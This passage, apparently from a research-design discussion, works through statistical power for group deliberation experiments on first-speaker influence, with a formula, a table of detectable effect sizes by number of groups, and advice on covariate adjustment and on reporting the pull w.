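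The number of groups limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. Members of a group influence one another, so each group produces only one independent result, however many people are in it. If G groups are split evenly between two versions, and the ratings of their final clauses have a standard deviation of σ, the smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is about

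2.8 × 2σ/√G

Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many groups. The table assumes that σ is 1.5 points and that the highest and lowest members of a group start 6 points apart on average. Dividing each difference by this 6-point gap gives w, the pull of the first speaker. The last column applies to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the clause requires a warning, if about half of the groups say yes.

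| Groups | Participants | Smallest detectable difference in ratings | Equivalent w | Smallest detectable difference in a yes-or-no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 | 1.3 points | 0.22 | 44 percentage points |
| 160 | 960 | 0.7 points | 0.11 | 22 percentage points |
| 280 | 1,680 | 0.5 points | 0.08 | 17 percentage points |
| 640 | 3,840 | 0.3 points | 0.06 | 11 percentage points |

A study with forty groups would miss a pull of 0.2, the value in the earlier invented example, about three times in ten, and a pull of 0.1 about three times in four. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that there is no pull. Meta's 2023 forum had 166 rooms, about enough to detect a pull of 0.1. Navajas and colleagues' experiment had 280 complete groups, so larger numbers are feasible, at least for short tasks.

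Researchers could detect smaller differences with the same number of groups by adjusting for the private ratings from the first step. If a group's average starting rating explains half of the variation in the final clauses, this adjustment shrinks the smallest detectable difference by about 30%, as much as doubling the number of groups would. Testing whether a speaker has more influence when the first clause supports them requires about four times as many groups to detect an effect of the same size.

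Opening with the most extreme members makes an effect easier to find, but it exaggerates the effect speaking order would have in an ordinary meeting. With a pull of 0.1, choosing one of those two speakers over the other would move the clause by 0.6 points. A speaker drawn by lot would typically start about 2.5 points from the average and move the clause by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers should report the pull, w, as well as the difference between the two versions, so that organizers can estimate the effect for their own speakers.
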